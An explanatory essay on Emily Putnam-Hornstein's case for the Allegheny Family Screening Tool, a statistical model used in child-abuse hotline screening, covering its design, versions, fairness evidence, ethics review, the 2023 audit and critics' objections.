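# Emily Putnam-Hornstein's Case for Predictive Risk Models in Child-Abuse Hotline Screening

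## How hotline screening works and what the Allegheny tool adds

Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a professor of social work at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, studies child abuse and neglect by linking records that public agencies keep separately, such as birth certificates, hospital files and child protection histories. She designed the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) with Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, who led the team. The tool is a statistical model that staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used since August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. Putnam-Hornstein argues that a publicly controlled model like this, with people still making the decisions, improves on screening without one.

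Putnam-Hornstein has a personal stake in the tool. Her curriculum vitae (Putnam-Hornstein, 2023) lists three contracts with the county and the total value of each: $300,000 for the original modeling project from 2014 to 2016, which a local foundation helped to fund, then $100,000 from 2017 to 2020 and $125,000 from 2020 to 2025 for data and statistical support. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado (2020) also wrote the method report for Hello Baby, a second county model. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) disclose that the county contracted Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan to build the AFST, that both still work with it on other projects, and that both have interests in a data consulting company, Social Data Analytics Ltd. Most of the public technical description of the AFST therefore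 comes from the people who built it or the agency that bought it, though this does not make their account wrong.

### From a phone call to a court order

A referral is a report to a child protection agency alleging that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. Schools, police, doctors, relatives and anonymous callers make them. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. It receives about 15,000 referrals a year, according to Alex Jutca, who leads analytics at the county's human services department, in Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*.

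State staff sort each referral before the county sees it. If the allegation meets the legal definition of abuse, the county must investigate, whatever anyone at the hotline thinks of it. Physical and sexual abuse dominate this group. The remainder, which Pennsylvania files under General Protective Services, mostly alleges neglect: poor physical care, a parent's drug use, the lack of an adequate home. This is much the larger group, 79 percent of referrals in 2017 according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). Only here does the county have a choice, and only here does the AFST play a part. (The software computes a score for abuse referrals too, but it has no bearing on whether the county investigates them.)

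A screener, the hotline worker who handles the referral, phones the person who made the report for more detail and searches the county's data warehouse for records on the people involved. The screener then recommends either investigating (screening the referral in) or closing it without an investigation (screening it out). A supervisor reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimates in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that the process typically takes 30 to 60 minutes.

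Before August 2016, the county's screeners relied on their own judgment. They could already look up records of foster care placements and arrests in the data warehouse, but they had little guidance on how to weigh them. Putnam-Hornstein's argument begins with the faults she sees in that arrangement.

Once a supervisor screens a referral in, an investigator from a regional office takes over. The investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and may gather medical information. State law allows 60 days for the investigation. The investigator and the investigator's own supervisor then close the matter or open a case, which can bring monitoring by a social worker or services for the family, voluntary or compulsory. In the most serious cases, a judge orders the child removed from home and placed in foster care. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted nearly 80,000 neglect referrals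 from January 2010 to September 2019, excluding families who already had an open case. Hotline staff screened in 44 percent of them. Courts ordered at least one child removed from home within three months in about 5 percent of all the referrals and 9 percent of those screened in.

### What the model computes

The AFST is a predictive risk model that uses existing records, without a questionnaire, to estimate how likely a later event is for a given child. In Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), the ethicists Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill describe the team's decision to score families only after a call had come in, rather than scoring every child at birth. The screener enters the people and allegations, then clicks to get the score.

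Staff must run the tool before they finalize a decision, but in late 2017 they did not always do so in time. They were short-staffed and overwhelmed with calls, so they sorted referrals by how serious each one sounded. Some of the referrals they had ranked least serious turned out, a week or two later, to be high risk on the AFST. The county now monitors how long each referral waits for its score.

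The tool uses records of past referrals and other contact with child protection, involvement with the courts and the county jail, contact with other county services, and the child's birth record. The records cover everyone on the referral: the child, parents, other children in the home and the alleged perpetrator. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), a method report that Putnam-Hornstein co-wrote, lists all the variables in the tool's second version. They include the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent spent in jail in the past year, whether the mother smoked before the pregnancy, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. The county left race out because it did not improve accuracy, but conceded that other predictors, such as criminal justice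 history, correlate with race.

The model uses these records to estimate the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. Nobody can observe what an investigation would have led to in a family that never had one, and the developers fitted the second version only to referrals that staff had screened in. They started with 82,211 child-referrals (one child on one referral) from April 2010 to July 2014, kept the 45,801 that led to an investigation, fitted the model to 70 percent of those and tested it on the rest. One of the main disputes between the tool's designers and its critics is whether removal is the right event to predict.

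The screener sees a score from 1 to 20, never the estimated probability. The tool ranks child-referrals by that probability and divides them into twenty equal groups, so a score of 20 means that a child is in the 5 percent at highest risk. In the test data for the second version, about 55 percent of those scoring 20 entered foster care within two years.

Every child in the household gets a score, whether or not the caller named that child as a victim, and the screener sees only the highest. The tool is designed so that 15 percent of child-referrals score from 18 to 20. Yet 24 percent of referrals met the county's high-risk rule in 2019, probably because a household with several children has several chances at a high score.

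The tool gives a referral no score when the data warehouse holds nothing beyond age, gender and address for anyone involved. The screener then decides without a score, as screeners did before the tool was introduced. In April 2017, this applied to roughly one referral in ten.

### Three versions

The first version, in use until November 2018, used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It predicted the chance that a child would be removed from home and the chance that a screened-out child would be referred again within two years. The screener saw the higher score. The developers dropped the second prediction for two reasons. A high score could simply reflect one parent's repeated calls during a custody dispute. Black children are also most overrepresented at the referral stage, so a model that predicts future referrals reproduces that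 imbalance.

For the second version, the developers also switched to LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and so drops weak predictors by shrinking their weights to zero. It kept 126 of the 451 candidate variables. The developers judged the result by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen referral that ended in removal has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not. Random guessing would give 50 percent. LASSO reached 76 percent on the test data, compared with 64 percent for logistic regression with the same candidate variables. Two more elaborate methods, each combining hundreds of decision trees, did about as well as LASSO, but a plain set of weights is easier to put into service and to debug.

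The developers originally reported an AUC of 77 to 78 percent for the first version of the tool, then found that siblings had been split between the training and test data, which inflated the result. The county's corrected figure is 70 percent.

In 2018 the team also added birth records, removed public benefits data that no longer matched the data behind the original model, and added the current allegation because screeners asked for it. The developers had left the allegation out because they thought screeners could assess it themselves, but agreed to include it because doing so raised staff confidence in the score.

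Version 3 dates from July 2019. Rittenhouse and colleagues still call it the most recent version in an article they last revised in May 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no version number. Judging by the public record, screeners still use Version 3 in 2026.

### What the screener sees

The display depends on the score and the children's ages. The latest published cutoffs come from a paper by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

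Suppose a neglect referral comes in, the highest score in the household is 18, and one of the children is four. This triggers the high-risk protocol, which applies to any score from 18 to 20 when a child under 16 is in the home. The screener sees a notice that the protocol applies, but not the score, and the software sets the decision to "screen in." A supervisor has to approve screening the referral out, and the county's 2019 rules required a written justification.

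If the highest score is 14, neither protocol applies, whatever the children's ages, so the tool shows the score itself. In the 2019 design, the score appears on a bar running from green at 1 to red at 20. The software doesn't recommend a response; the screener considers the score alongside the allegation and the family's history and makes a recommendation, and the supervisor decides.

A household of teenagers with a highest score of 9 falls under the low-risk protocol, which covers scores from 1 to 12 when every child is at least seven. Again a notice replaces the number, but this time the default is to screen out. Staff can still send an investigator. The county describes this as an override by a supervisor, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues write that screening in such a referral needs no supervisor's approval. If the household also included a five-year-old, the protocol would not apply,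 and the screener would see the 9 and have no default.

Supervisors often use their discretion. While the first version was in use, they screened in only 61 percent of the referrals that the software labeled "mandatory" screen-ins. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributed this partly to older children who had long histories in county systems but whose current allegations staff did not see as abuse or neglect. Jutca described a similar case to Statecraft, in which a young person is at risk of juvenile probation but in no evident danger at home. He also described the reverse, in which a family's records show little cause for concern but the allegation is serious enough that staff want to investigate anyway.

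The cutoffs have changed over time, mostly at the low end. The county had no low-risk protocol before November 2018. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the original rule required a score under 11 and no child younger than 12, and it covered only 4 percent of referrals. The county widened it to the present range in October 2019. For a household with a top score of 12 and a youngest child of eight, the screener would have seen a number in summer 2019 but a recommendation to screen out by the end of the year. The high-risk threshold has stayed at 18, although county documents differ on whether a sixteen-year-old is young enough to trigger it.

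The score is used only at the hotline. In 2019 the county considered wider uses, such as showing it to the manager who oversees investigations, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services stated in its 2024 paper that investigators and later caseworkers never see it. Investigators also work in different offices from screeners and have little chance to hear the score from them. An investigator's findings are therefore not a direct reaction to the score, though it affects them indirectly by helping to determine which families are investigated.

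## Putnam-Hornstein's argument and her conditions for responsible use

Putnam-Hornstein's case begins with the number of hotline calls. In *Predictive Risk Modeling for Child Protection*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Stagner (2019) count more than 3.6 million referrals a year in the United States, involving about 6 million children. They estimate that agencies investigate around one American child in three by the age of 18. In Center for Health Journalism's *Can big data help prevent child abuse and neglect?* (2019), Putnam-Hornstein questioned whether a third of American children are "so endangered" that the child welfare system has to intervene. She thinks so many calls make it hard to pick out the children who do need protection.

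She therefore wants a model to spare low-risk families an investigation and direct staff toward the small group of high-risk referrals. She has been modest about how well it can do this, saying in the same interview that she hoped for "slightly better decisions" on the margin and that the tool was no crystal ball. The title of her talk, listed as UNC's *Predictive Risk Modeling* (2022), is bolder and calls the method "controversial (but necessary)."

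### The comparison with existing practice

Allegheny's screeners could already search the county's data warehouse, but one referral can involve several people. According to Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, reading everyone's full history could take hours. The county also had no way to make staff weigh the records consistently, so a father's recent arrest might decide one referral and be ignored in a similar one.

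Rittenhouse and colleagues identify two more faults. The county could not confirm that a screener had looked at the records. Screeners also never learned what happened to the families they had screened in or out, so they had little chance to improve.

From April 2010 to May 2016, staff screened out 52 percent of referrals, and 53 percent of the children they screened out were referred again within two years. The second figure is weak evidence of error, since a repeat call doesn't necessarily mean that a child is in danger. Chouldechova and colleagues make a stronger point about critical incidents, such as a child's death. Reviewers found many such cases in which staff had repeatedly screened out calls. Each decision was defensible on its own, but the full history showed that the agency should have stepped in.

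The county also used the model to score old referrals. Social Work Today reports that staff had screened out 27 percent of the cases the model rated highest-risk and screened in 48 percent of those it rated lowest-risk. These figures show only that the staff and the model disagreed. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the model was usually closer to the truth, citing research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 that has generally found statistical models to predict more accurately than experts. That research is a good reason to expect the same at a hotline, but it doesn't prove it.

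Putnam-Hornstein concludes that a model should be judged against this practice, not against a perfect screener. "No one thinks the current system is free of bias," she told Social Work Today. An error rate that looks alarming in isolation may still be an improvement. The argument is sound but incomplete, because existing practice is not the only alternative to a model. The county could have logged screeners' searches or told screeners how their cases turned out.

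### Consistency

The AFST applies fixed weights, so two referrals with the same records get the same score, whoever takes the call and however busy the hotline is. Human screeners can't guarantee that consistency. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a screener might be swayed by personal experience, the current caseload, or the memory of a recent, unrelated case in which a child was gravely harmed.

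Turnover makes this worse. Putnam-Hornstein also led development of a model that Los Angeles County supervisors use during investigations, not at the hotline. In *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022) quote a supervisor who said the department had hired 3,000 workers in four years. They argue that the offices with the most trouble keeping experienced staff often have the most cases and the hardest ones.

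The model's design all but guarantees consistent scores, but whether decisions are consistent depends on the people using it. In the AFST's early data, some supervisors overrode high scores more often than others did, and decisions followed the screeners' own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they followed the score. A model can also be consistently wrong, because a misleading kind of record pushes every score it affects in the same direction, whereas two screeners might at least make different mistakes.

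### Transparency

A screener's notes record little of the reasoning behind a decision, and the county can't rerun that decision with one fact changed to see what difference the fact made. It can do this with a model. It can also estimate in advance how often the model will be wrong and plan for those errors. Dare and Gambrill (2017) stress this last advantage in *Ethical Analysis*, their review of the tool.

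The developers made two mistakes that made the model look more accurate than it was. They split siblings between the training and test data, and they picked the first version's 71 variables using all the data, including the part they later used for testing. Once they noticed, they could repeat the test properly and publish the result, which nobody could do for a screener's judgment calls in 2015. However, the tool was already in use when they found the errors.

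This too is a claim about the model alone, provided its owner lets outsiders inspect it. But the openness mostly benefits auditors, because the screener sees a number without reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues concede that even a simple model can explain a score only in a limited sense, because its predictors are correlated with the outcome and need not cause it. A high score means that a family's records resemble those of families whose children were removed, but it doesn't identify what, if anything, is wrong at home.

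### Fairness

Putnam-Hornstein's Los Angeles report attributes unequal treatment to structural racism and individual bias, and accepts that both human decisions and the resulting records reflect them. But she argues that people can measure bias in a model and then reduce it. She told Social Work Today that standardized scores "might help surface disparate treatment." For instance, a low score might make a caseworker rethink an assumption or prompt a supervisor to discuss the case before anyone decides.

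Chouldechova and colleagues describe two ways in which bias could produce a racial gap in screening. Screeners may investigate Black families at a lower level of risk than White families, or they may overestimate the risk to Black children in the first place. If the problem is uneven thresholds, a score offers a simple remedy: apply the same cutoff to everyone. If the problem is overestimated risk, researchers can check whether the model shares it by testing its calibration. A model is calibrated by race if, at any given score, the same share of children in each racial group is later removed from home:

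P(removal | score, race) = P(removal | score)

The team ran this test on a reconstruction of the AFST's first version, using 14,417 screened-in child-referrals not used to fit it. Among children with the top score of 20, 50 percent of Black children and 30 percent of White children were later removed. The model had therefore overestimated the risk to White children relative to Black children. A White child who scored 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child who scored 18. The team considered recalibrating the scores within each racial group. Screeners' notes would be unlikely to yield such a specific diagnosis.

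Whether the result is reassuring depends on how fair the removals are. If caseworkers and courts remove Black children too readily, the 50 percent includes their bias, and a perfectly calibrated model would reproduce it. The paper makes this limit explicit with what it calls the oracle test, which identifies the worries that would remain even if an oracle foresaw every removal without error. These include bias in the removals and doubts about whether removal is what a screener should care about and whether any service would help the family.

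A calibrated model will also generally have unequal rates of false alarms or missed cases when removal rates differ between groups. With a cutoff that flagged the riskiest quarter of referrals, the reconstructed AFST raised markedly more false alarms for mixed-race children. Somebody has to decide which inequality matters more, and the authors leave that open.

They also concede that a predictive risk model is, in a sense, a formal version of statistical discrimination, in which people use easily observed traits such as race or zip code to guess at hidden ones. They respond that the model draws on hundreds of details about the case, and that restricting it to proven causes would make it less accurate.

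Research by the AFST's developers, which Dare and Gambrill cite, offers some indirect support. County policy at the time required a field screen, a visit before the screening decision, for children under seven. In those cases, screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children. For older children who had no field screen, screeners were more inclined to screen in Black children than White children. This suggests that better information narrows the racial gap, although a visit provides a very different kind of information from a score.

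Of the three claims, fairness depends most on how staff behave. Chouldechova and colleagues write that "fairness is a process property, not just a model property." A calibrated score can't help a Black family if the screener ignores it. In Los Angeles, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues used the model differently, to audit the hotline. It flagged referrals of Black children that looked low in complexity but that staff had still screened in, so that the county could review those decisions.

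### The ethics review

Before launching the AFST, the county commissioned an ethics review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a social work professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The county calls the review independent, but Dare had already worked with the developers. Putnam-Hornstein's curriculum vitae lists a $2,000 contract from 2013 to develop a similar model for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, with Dare and Vaithianathan as co-leaders and herself as co-investigator.

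Dare and Gambrill judged the AFST ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations. They also saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure." They reasoned that screeners will make these decisions anyway, and every method makes errors. A false alarm brings stigma and intrusion, and a missed case leaves a child unprotected. A more accurate method produces fewer of both errors, so an agency that rejects it accepts avoidable harm.

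They took consent seriously but thought it was nearly impossible to obtain, since families often have no real choice about giving data to public agencies. They found the AFST acceptable because it is used after a call about a particular child, which gives the county some reason to look into the family. The county would not have that reason if it scored every newborn. A diligent screener could also have looked up the same records without the tool.

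Dare and Gambrill contrasted the tool's handling of race with predictive policing. Police stop young Black men more often, so they find more offenses among them, and using a model trained on those records leads to still more stops. Dare and Gambrill thought child protection was different because a high score leads to a visit meant to establish the real risk and offer help. Much of their case depends on this, and critics dispute that families experience an investigation as help.

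The argument also assumes that the model is more accurate than the alternatives and that something useful follows from a correct prediction. Dare and Gambrill raised the second point when they asked what good it is to diagnose more asthma if nobody treats it effectively. Their approval depended on staff training, continued monitoring, effective services and enough money, and they warned the county not to use the tool as an opportunity to cut resources.

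In its reply, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2017) reported that it had given staff three hours of training and hired two outside organizations to evaluate the tool. The reviewers had also asked for protocols on using information about relatives who were not the main concern of a call. The county replied that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, because the tool used only data that the county owned and screeners could already see.

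### Four conditions

Putnam-Hornstein has defended the safeguards around the AFST in work she co-signed, but the county set most of them. They come from several documents, and some are firmer than others.

Public ownership guards against a secret formula that neither the agency nor the public can examine. Illinois canceled a contract with two Florida firms partly because of such secrecy, according to the Center for Health Journalism. Allegheny County's contract with the developers gave it the code, including the weights, and free use of whatever they produced. The developers also gave it the research data and enough documentation for outsiders to replicate the model. Ownership allows the county to open the model to scrutiny but does not require it to. The county was in charge from the start, issuing a request for proposals in 2014 for better uses of its data, and the project settled on hotline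 screening only in mid-2015.

Community consultation is meant to give families a chance to question a tool before an agency uses it on them. Marc Cherna, then the county's human services director, told Social Work Today that parents, users of county services, lawyers and advocacy groups gave their views before the launch. Chouldechova and colleagues write that such meetings led to strong community acceptance, but offer no survey to support this. Consultation was the county's practice, and Dare and Gambrill did not include it in their recommendations. Consultation also gave families no right to opt out of being scored.

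Putnam-Hornstein co-wrote *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019), a study of how affected people view algorithmic decisions. The researchers held workshops in the United States with 83 people, some from families that had dealt with child protection and others who worked for agencies or service providers. Participants were not very comfortable with algorithmic decisions, and a significant reason was their general distrust of the existing system. The study recommends more transparency and better communication.

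That may be harder than it sounds. In slides on the research, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, Chouldechova (2020) reports that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they considered it threatening to tell a mother that women like her had a one-in-five chance of losing their child, and they wholly opposed mentioning a statistical tool in that setting. If people distrust the agency itself, a clearer account of its model may not reassure them. The workshops took place in 2018, two years after the AFST's launch, so they could not have informed the county's original decision. A qualitative study of 83 people from three groups also cannot establish how common these views are among families.

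The rule that the tool may support decisions but not make them guards against errors caused by missing facts. A family with unremarkable records may have a child in immediate danger, and the caller may be the only person who knows. In Undark's *New Algorithms Perpetuate Old Biases in Child Welfare Cases*, Putnam-Hornstein said that judging the severity of a report remained a job for staff. *Risk assessment and decision making in child protective services* (Cuccaro-Alamin, Foust and colleagues, 2017), a review she co-wrote, also presents predictive risk models as a complement to current methods.

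The county's policy, stated in its 2017 reply, is that the score is one more piece of information and should never override a worker's clinical judgment. The high-risk protocol fits poorly with this policy because it makes investigation the default. Chouldechova and colleagues also give a practical reason for keeping people in charge. They write that full automation is "out of the question" until an AI system can properly assess all the relevant risks. Read literally, that would allow automation once such a system existed.

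Keeping scores out of court prevents a judge from treating a prediction based on what happened to other families as evidence against a particular parent. It also prevents a feedback loop. The developers chose to predict removal partly because screeners don't decide it, so they can't make a prediction come true by following it. But a judge who saw the score could make the prediction come true by ordering a removal because of it.

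The ban follows from a broader county rule that limits the score to hotline use. A notice on the tool's screen prohibits using the score in investigations or other decisions, and the county trained staff that a score is not evidence that an allegation is true. Dare and Gambrill had recommended limiting access to trained people who needed the score for child protection, which could arguably include a judge. The county restricted access further, to trained workers with a direct need.

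Putnam-Hornstein has not applied the same limits everywhere. Allegheny hides scores from investigators so that they don't look for evidence to confirm them. In Los Angeles, the model alerts investigation supervisors to the 10 percent of cases with the highest predicted risk of removal, so that they can supervise more closely where mistakes would be most serious. In the test data, about 57 percent of the children it would have flagged entered foster care within two years, compared with 8 percent of the others. Her report describes the model as placed between decision points so that it can "support but not dictate" what staff do, but alerting supervisors still carries some of the risk of bias that Allegheny chose to avoid.

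### Federal support in 2026

Mathematica's *Can Algorithms Be Fair, Transparent, and Protect Children?* (2020) reports that by March 2020, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were working with two counties in Colorado and had joined the research firm to offer similar help around the country. Adoption remained slow, and in December 2025 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the US health department, held a roundtable to encourage it. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended, but only four of the states represented had counties using such models. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that agencies had relied for too long on individual judgment and experience alone.

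ACF's issue brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) followed in March. It presents predictive risk models as more accurate and consistent than existing methods, with the potential to reduce disparities and make decisions easier to scrutinize. This is close to Putnam-Hornstein's case, but ACF mainly compares models with structured assessment tools, the questionnaires that it says most agencies rely on, whereas the AFST's screeners had been using unaided judgment. A model that beats a poor questionnaire won't necessarily beat an experienced screener with good records, or the reverse.

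The brief also suggests wider uses, such as assigning staff and matching children with foster carers. Its key points describe the models as support for staff, but include nothing on public ownership, consulting families or keeping scores out of court.

*Predictive analytics in child welfare*, by the technology vendor CAI, describes a planned $6 million federal program with expected awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, enough for 10 to 15 demonstration sites. CAI writes that the federal agency wants the sites to apply early adopters' lessons from the start.

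## The critics' objections and the replies

Federal officials want more agencies to use predictive risk models, but critics of the AFST have argued since 2018 that it predicts the wrong thing. The most persistent critic is Richard Wexler, executive director of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group that thinks agencies take far too many children from their parents.

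### What removal measures

In a March 2018 letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Many problems with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Wexler wrote that the AFST "doesn't predict child abuse." At the time, it predicted whether someone would report the family again and whether the child would enter foster care. Wexler thinks poverty alone can lead to another report. If a caller mistakes a family's poverty for neglect, and the family is still poor a year later, someone may well make the same mistake again. A prediction of another report then counts as correct, although nobody has harmed the child.

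Sarah Morris, a lawyer who works with Colorado's office for parents' legal representation, makes a similar complaint about removal in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* She says such a model only forecasts what "this biased system" will do next.

The developers stopped predicting repeat referrals in November 2018, partly for reasons close to Wexler's, but they kept predicting removal. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes this target as safety problems so serious that a judge orders the child out of the home. Erin Dalton, who directs the department, made the same point in the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), saying that if a case reaches court, there are lawyers on both sides, a judge and evidence.

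The judge does provide a check, but sees only the cases that the agency brings, and those begin with an investigation. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago who otherwise thinks well of the Allegheny model, told the Associated Press that contact with an investigator itself raises a child's chance of removal. Removal therefore reflects both the danger at home and the way agencies and courts respond to it, and researchers can't separate the two using the county's child protection records. A better test would use an outcome the agency doesn't control, such as injuries treated in hospitals. The strength of Wexler's objection depends largely on the results of such tests.

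### Records of the poor

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks spent a year reporting on the AFST for her book *Automating Inequality*. She wrote that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting," a line that Wexler's letter quotes. Her objection is about whose records the county holds. A parent who gets mental health care through a public program leaves a record in the data warehouse, but a parent who pays a private therapist doesn't.

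On January 31, 2018, the county released an unsigned statement objecting to an excerpt from the book, including its description of the tool as targeting poor families. Eubanks (2018) replied in February by quoting Dalton, who then ran the department's data office. Dalton had told her, "We definitely oversample the poor," but added that the data could still help protect children. Eubanks also took the statement to mean that receiving public services raised the score of 55 percent of families. If she read it correctly, those services did not raise the score for the other 45 percent.

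County officials have since been fairly open about the imbalance. Bruce Noel, who oversees the screeners, told the Associated Press that people involved with public systems will get higher scores than White middle-class families. Dalton said the county was considering adding private insurance data. That would reduce the imbalance in the records by gathering more information about better-off families, which is unlikely to satisfy anyone who objects to the surveillance itself.

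The county also argues that the AFST uses only information its staff could already look up. That is true, but a busy screener might never open a file that the model uses every time.

Putnam-Hornstein doesn't accept that poor families look riskier only because the county watches them more closely. In 2021 she signed a paper by a group convened by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Wexler attacks the paper in NCCPR's *Another child welfare scholar with an agenda* (2021). He quotes its estimate that poor children are maltreated at five times the rate of other children, and replies that the law effectively defines poverty as neglect, so the estimate partly counts poverty twice. Agency records can't settle the dispute, because they are partly a product of the agency's own decisions.

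The same paper suggested in-person checks on some children as a condition of renewing their families' public benefits, if the children weren't in school and no medical professional had seen them recently. The proposal helps explain why Wexler distrusts Putnam-Hornstein's assurances about how agencies will use such data, though it has nothing to do with the AFST. Putnam-Hornstein told the Associated Press that she joined the group because she sees a need for reform, and that algorithmic aids can guard against "subjectivity and bias."

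Wexler also warns that parents will avoid public programs if using them can raise their score. Dalton opposes telling parents their scores because that could also discourage them from seeking services. Keeping the scores secret may prevent some of this avoidance, but not among parents who already know how the tool works.

### The 2023 audit

The most detailed outside criticism came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that analyzes data on human rights abuses. HRDAG says the two groups investigated for more than a year. In the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, they argue that choices the developers treated as technical were policy decisions that no public body had debated.

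The county gave the auditors the model's weights, three months of live data from early 2021, and anonymized referral records from 2010 to 2014. The referral records had roughly 800 variables and were nearly the same data that the developers had used for the second version. The auditors recalculated scores under different rules, then removed groups of variables and refitted the model. They mostly studied the version in use in July 2021, which they call V2.1. Their numbering doesn't match that of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who date Version 3 to 2019, so it is unclear how closely the results apply to the current model.

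The auditors first criticized the rule that gives a household its highest child's score. In their example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old, whose own score is low, but the eldest child's score puts the whole referral under the high-risk protocol. When the auditors scored each child separately, the shares of Black and non-Black families were similar at most score levels, but when they applied the household rule, a gap appeared at the highest scores.

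They also found large gaps in what they call "ever-in" variables, which record whether someone has ever been in a particular system. A parent who once spent time in the county jail is flagged even if no conviction followed.

| Marker or label | Households with a Black member | Other households |
|---|---:|---:|
| Someone has been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
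| Someone has been eligible for public benefits covered by the data | 97% | 80% |
| High-risk protocol would apply | 33% | 20% |

The auditors say larger families don't explain the gap in high-risk labels, because Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. However, the auditors couldn't compare households by total number of residents.

The county had defended the tool as a way to use as much information as possible. The auditors' best evidence against this defense is that some of the information barely improved the model's accuracy. Their baseline model had an AUC of 0.739, which fell to 0.737 when they removed either the juvenile probation records or the ever-in variables. Removing both groups and the behavioral health data together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. If two models rank children about equally well, the county has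 little to gain in accuracy by choosing the one that marks people permanently.

Removing the ever-in variables would not have closed the racial gap, though. Among referrals with at least five people on record, the high-risk protocol would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of other households. Without the ever-in variables, this 17.4-point gap would have fallen only to 15.6 points. Most of the gap must have other sources, perhaps variables that carry much of the same information.

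The auditors also object that the developers tested individual children's scores, while screeners see one result per household. When the auditors measured the tool in ways closer to its actual use, it sometimes had a lower AUC, more false alarms and wider racial gaps in performance. This is a fair criticism of the published accuracy figures. But county policy already required staff to assess every child on a referral, so the criticism doesn't show that a screener should consider only the child named in the call.

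The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The developers did answer a related question about their 2017 report, which had called a cutoff for choosing variables "rather arbitrary," a phrase the auditors emphasized. In Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, they replied that the phrase referred to work more than five years earlier, when they were exploring over 800 variables. Their reply puts the phrase in context but doesn't explain why the later model needed markers that barely improved it.

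### Parents with disabilities and the federal inquiry

V2.1 contained three variables from behavioral health records, including whether the alleged perpetrator had any history in them. The auditors found people whose records differed only in that variable. Those with a history scored up to three points higher, enough to move a household from 15 to the high-risk threshold of 18, though some scored no higher. Other versions used diagnoses such as schizophrenia, or receipt of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities.

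Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, told the ABA Journal that the Americans with Disabilities Act bars government bodies from using screening criteria that single out disabled people. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objects that such criteria describe traits instead of behavior. She told the Associated Press that there is no evidence that disabled parents harm their children at higher rates.

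Putnam-Hornstein told the ABA Journal that parental mental health and substance use are risk factors, and that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment tool, "either computerized or manual," that ignored them. The county told the Associated Press that disability data can help predict outcomes and that disabled parents may need more services. These replies show that the practice is common and that the data correlate with removal, but, as with race, a variable may predict biased removals without indicating danger. The replies also don't answer Powell's legal point, and the audit weakens the case that the data are necessary to the model.

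In the best-known case, Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their seven-month-old daughter to a hospital in October 2021 because she was refusing her bottle. Doctors found her dehydrated and malnourished, and the county took her into foster care the next month. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represented Andrew Hackney, says a caseworker later told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." County rules bar investigators and caseworkers from seeing the score. If the caseworker did say this, either someone had broken the rule or the caseworker was guessing.

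Nobody outside the county knows what the family scored, or whether the score mattered. The couple sued the county and several of its staff in February 2024. Ward (2024), in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*, quotes the hotline referral from their complaint. The referral explicitly identified both parents as having intellectual disabilities, so the screener would have known this without any model. The claims Ward reports are about how caseworkers treated the family, which could have been discriminatory whatever the score. The case is therefore weak evidence against the AFST in particular, and it fits Putnam-Hornstein's point that bias predates the model. The girl's foster parents have since adopted her, according to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter because they are intellectually disabled*.

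The federal inquiry grew out of similar complaints. Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* that Justice Department civil rights lawyers had encouraged people to file formal complaints about the tool. Frank filed one for the Hackneys in October 2022. In January 2023 the county said it had not heard from the department, and Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan said they were unaware of any scrutiny. Frank told the ABA Journal that the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment.

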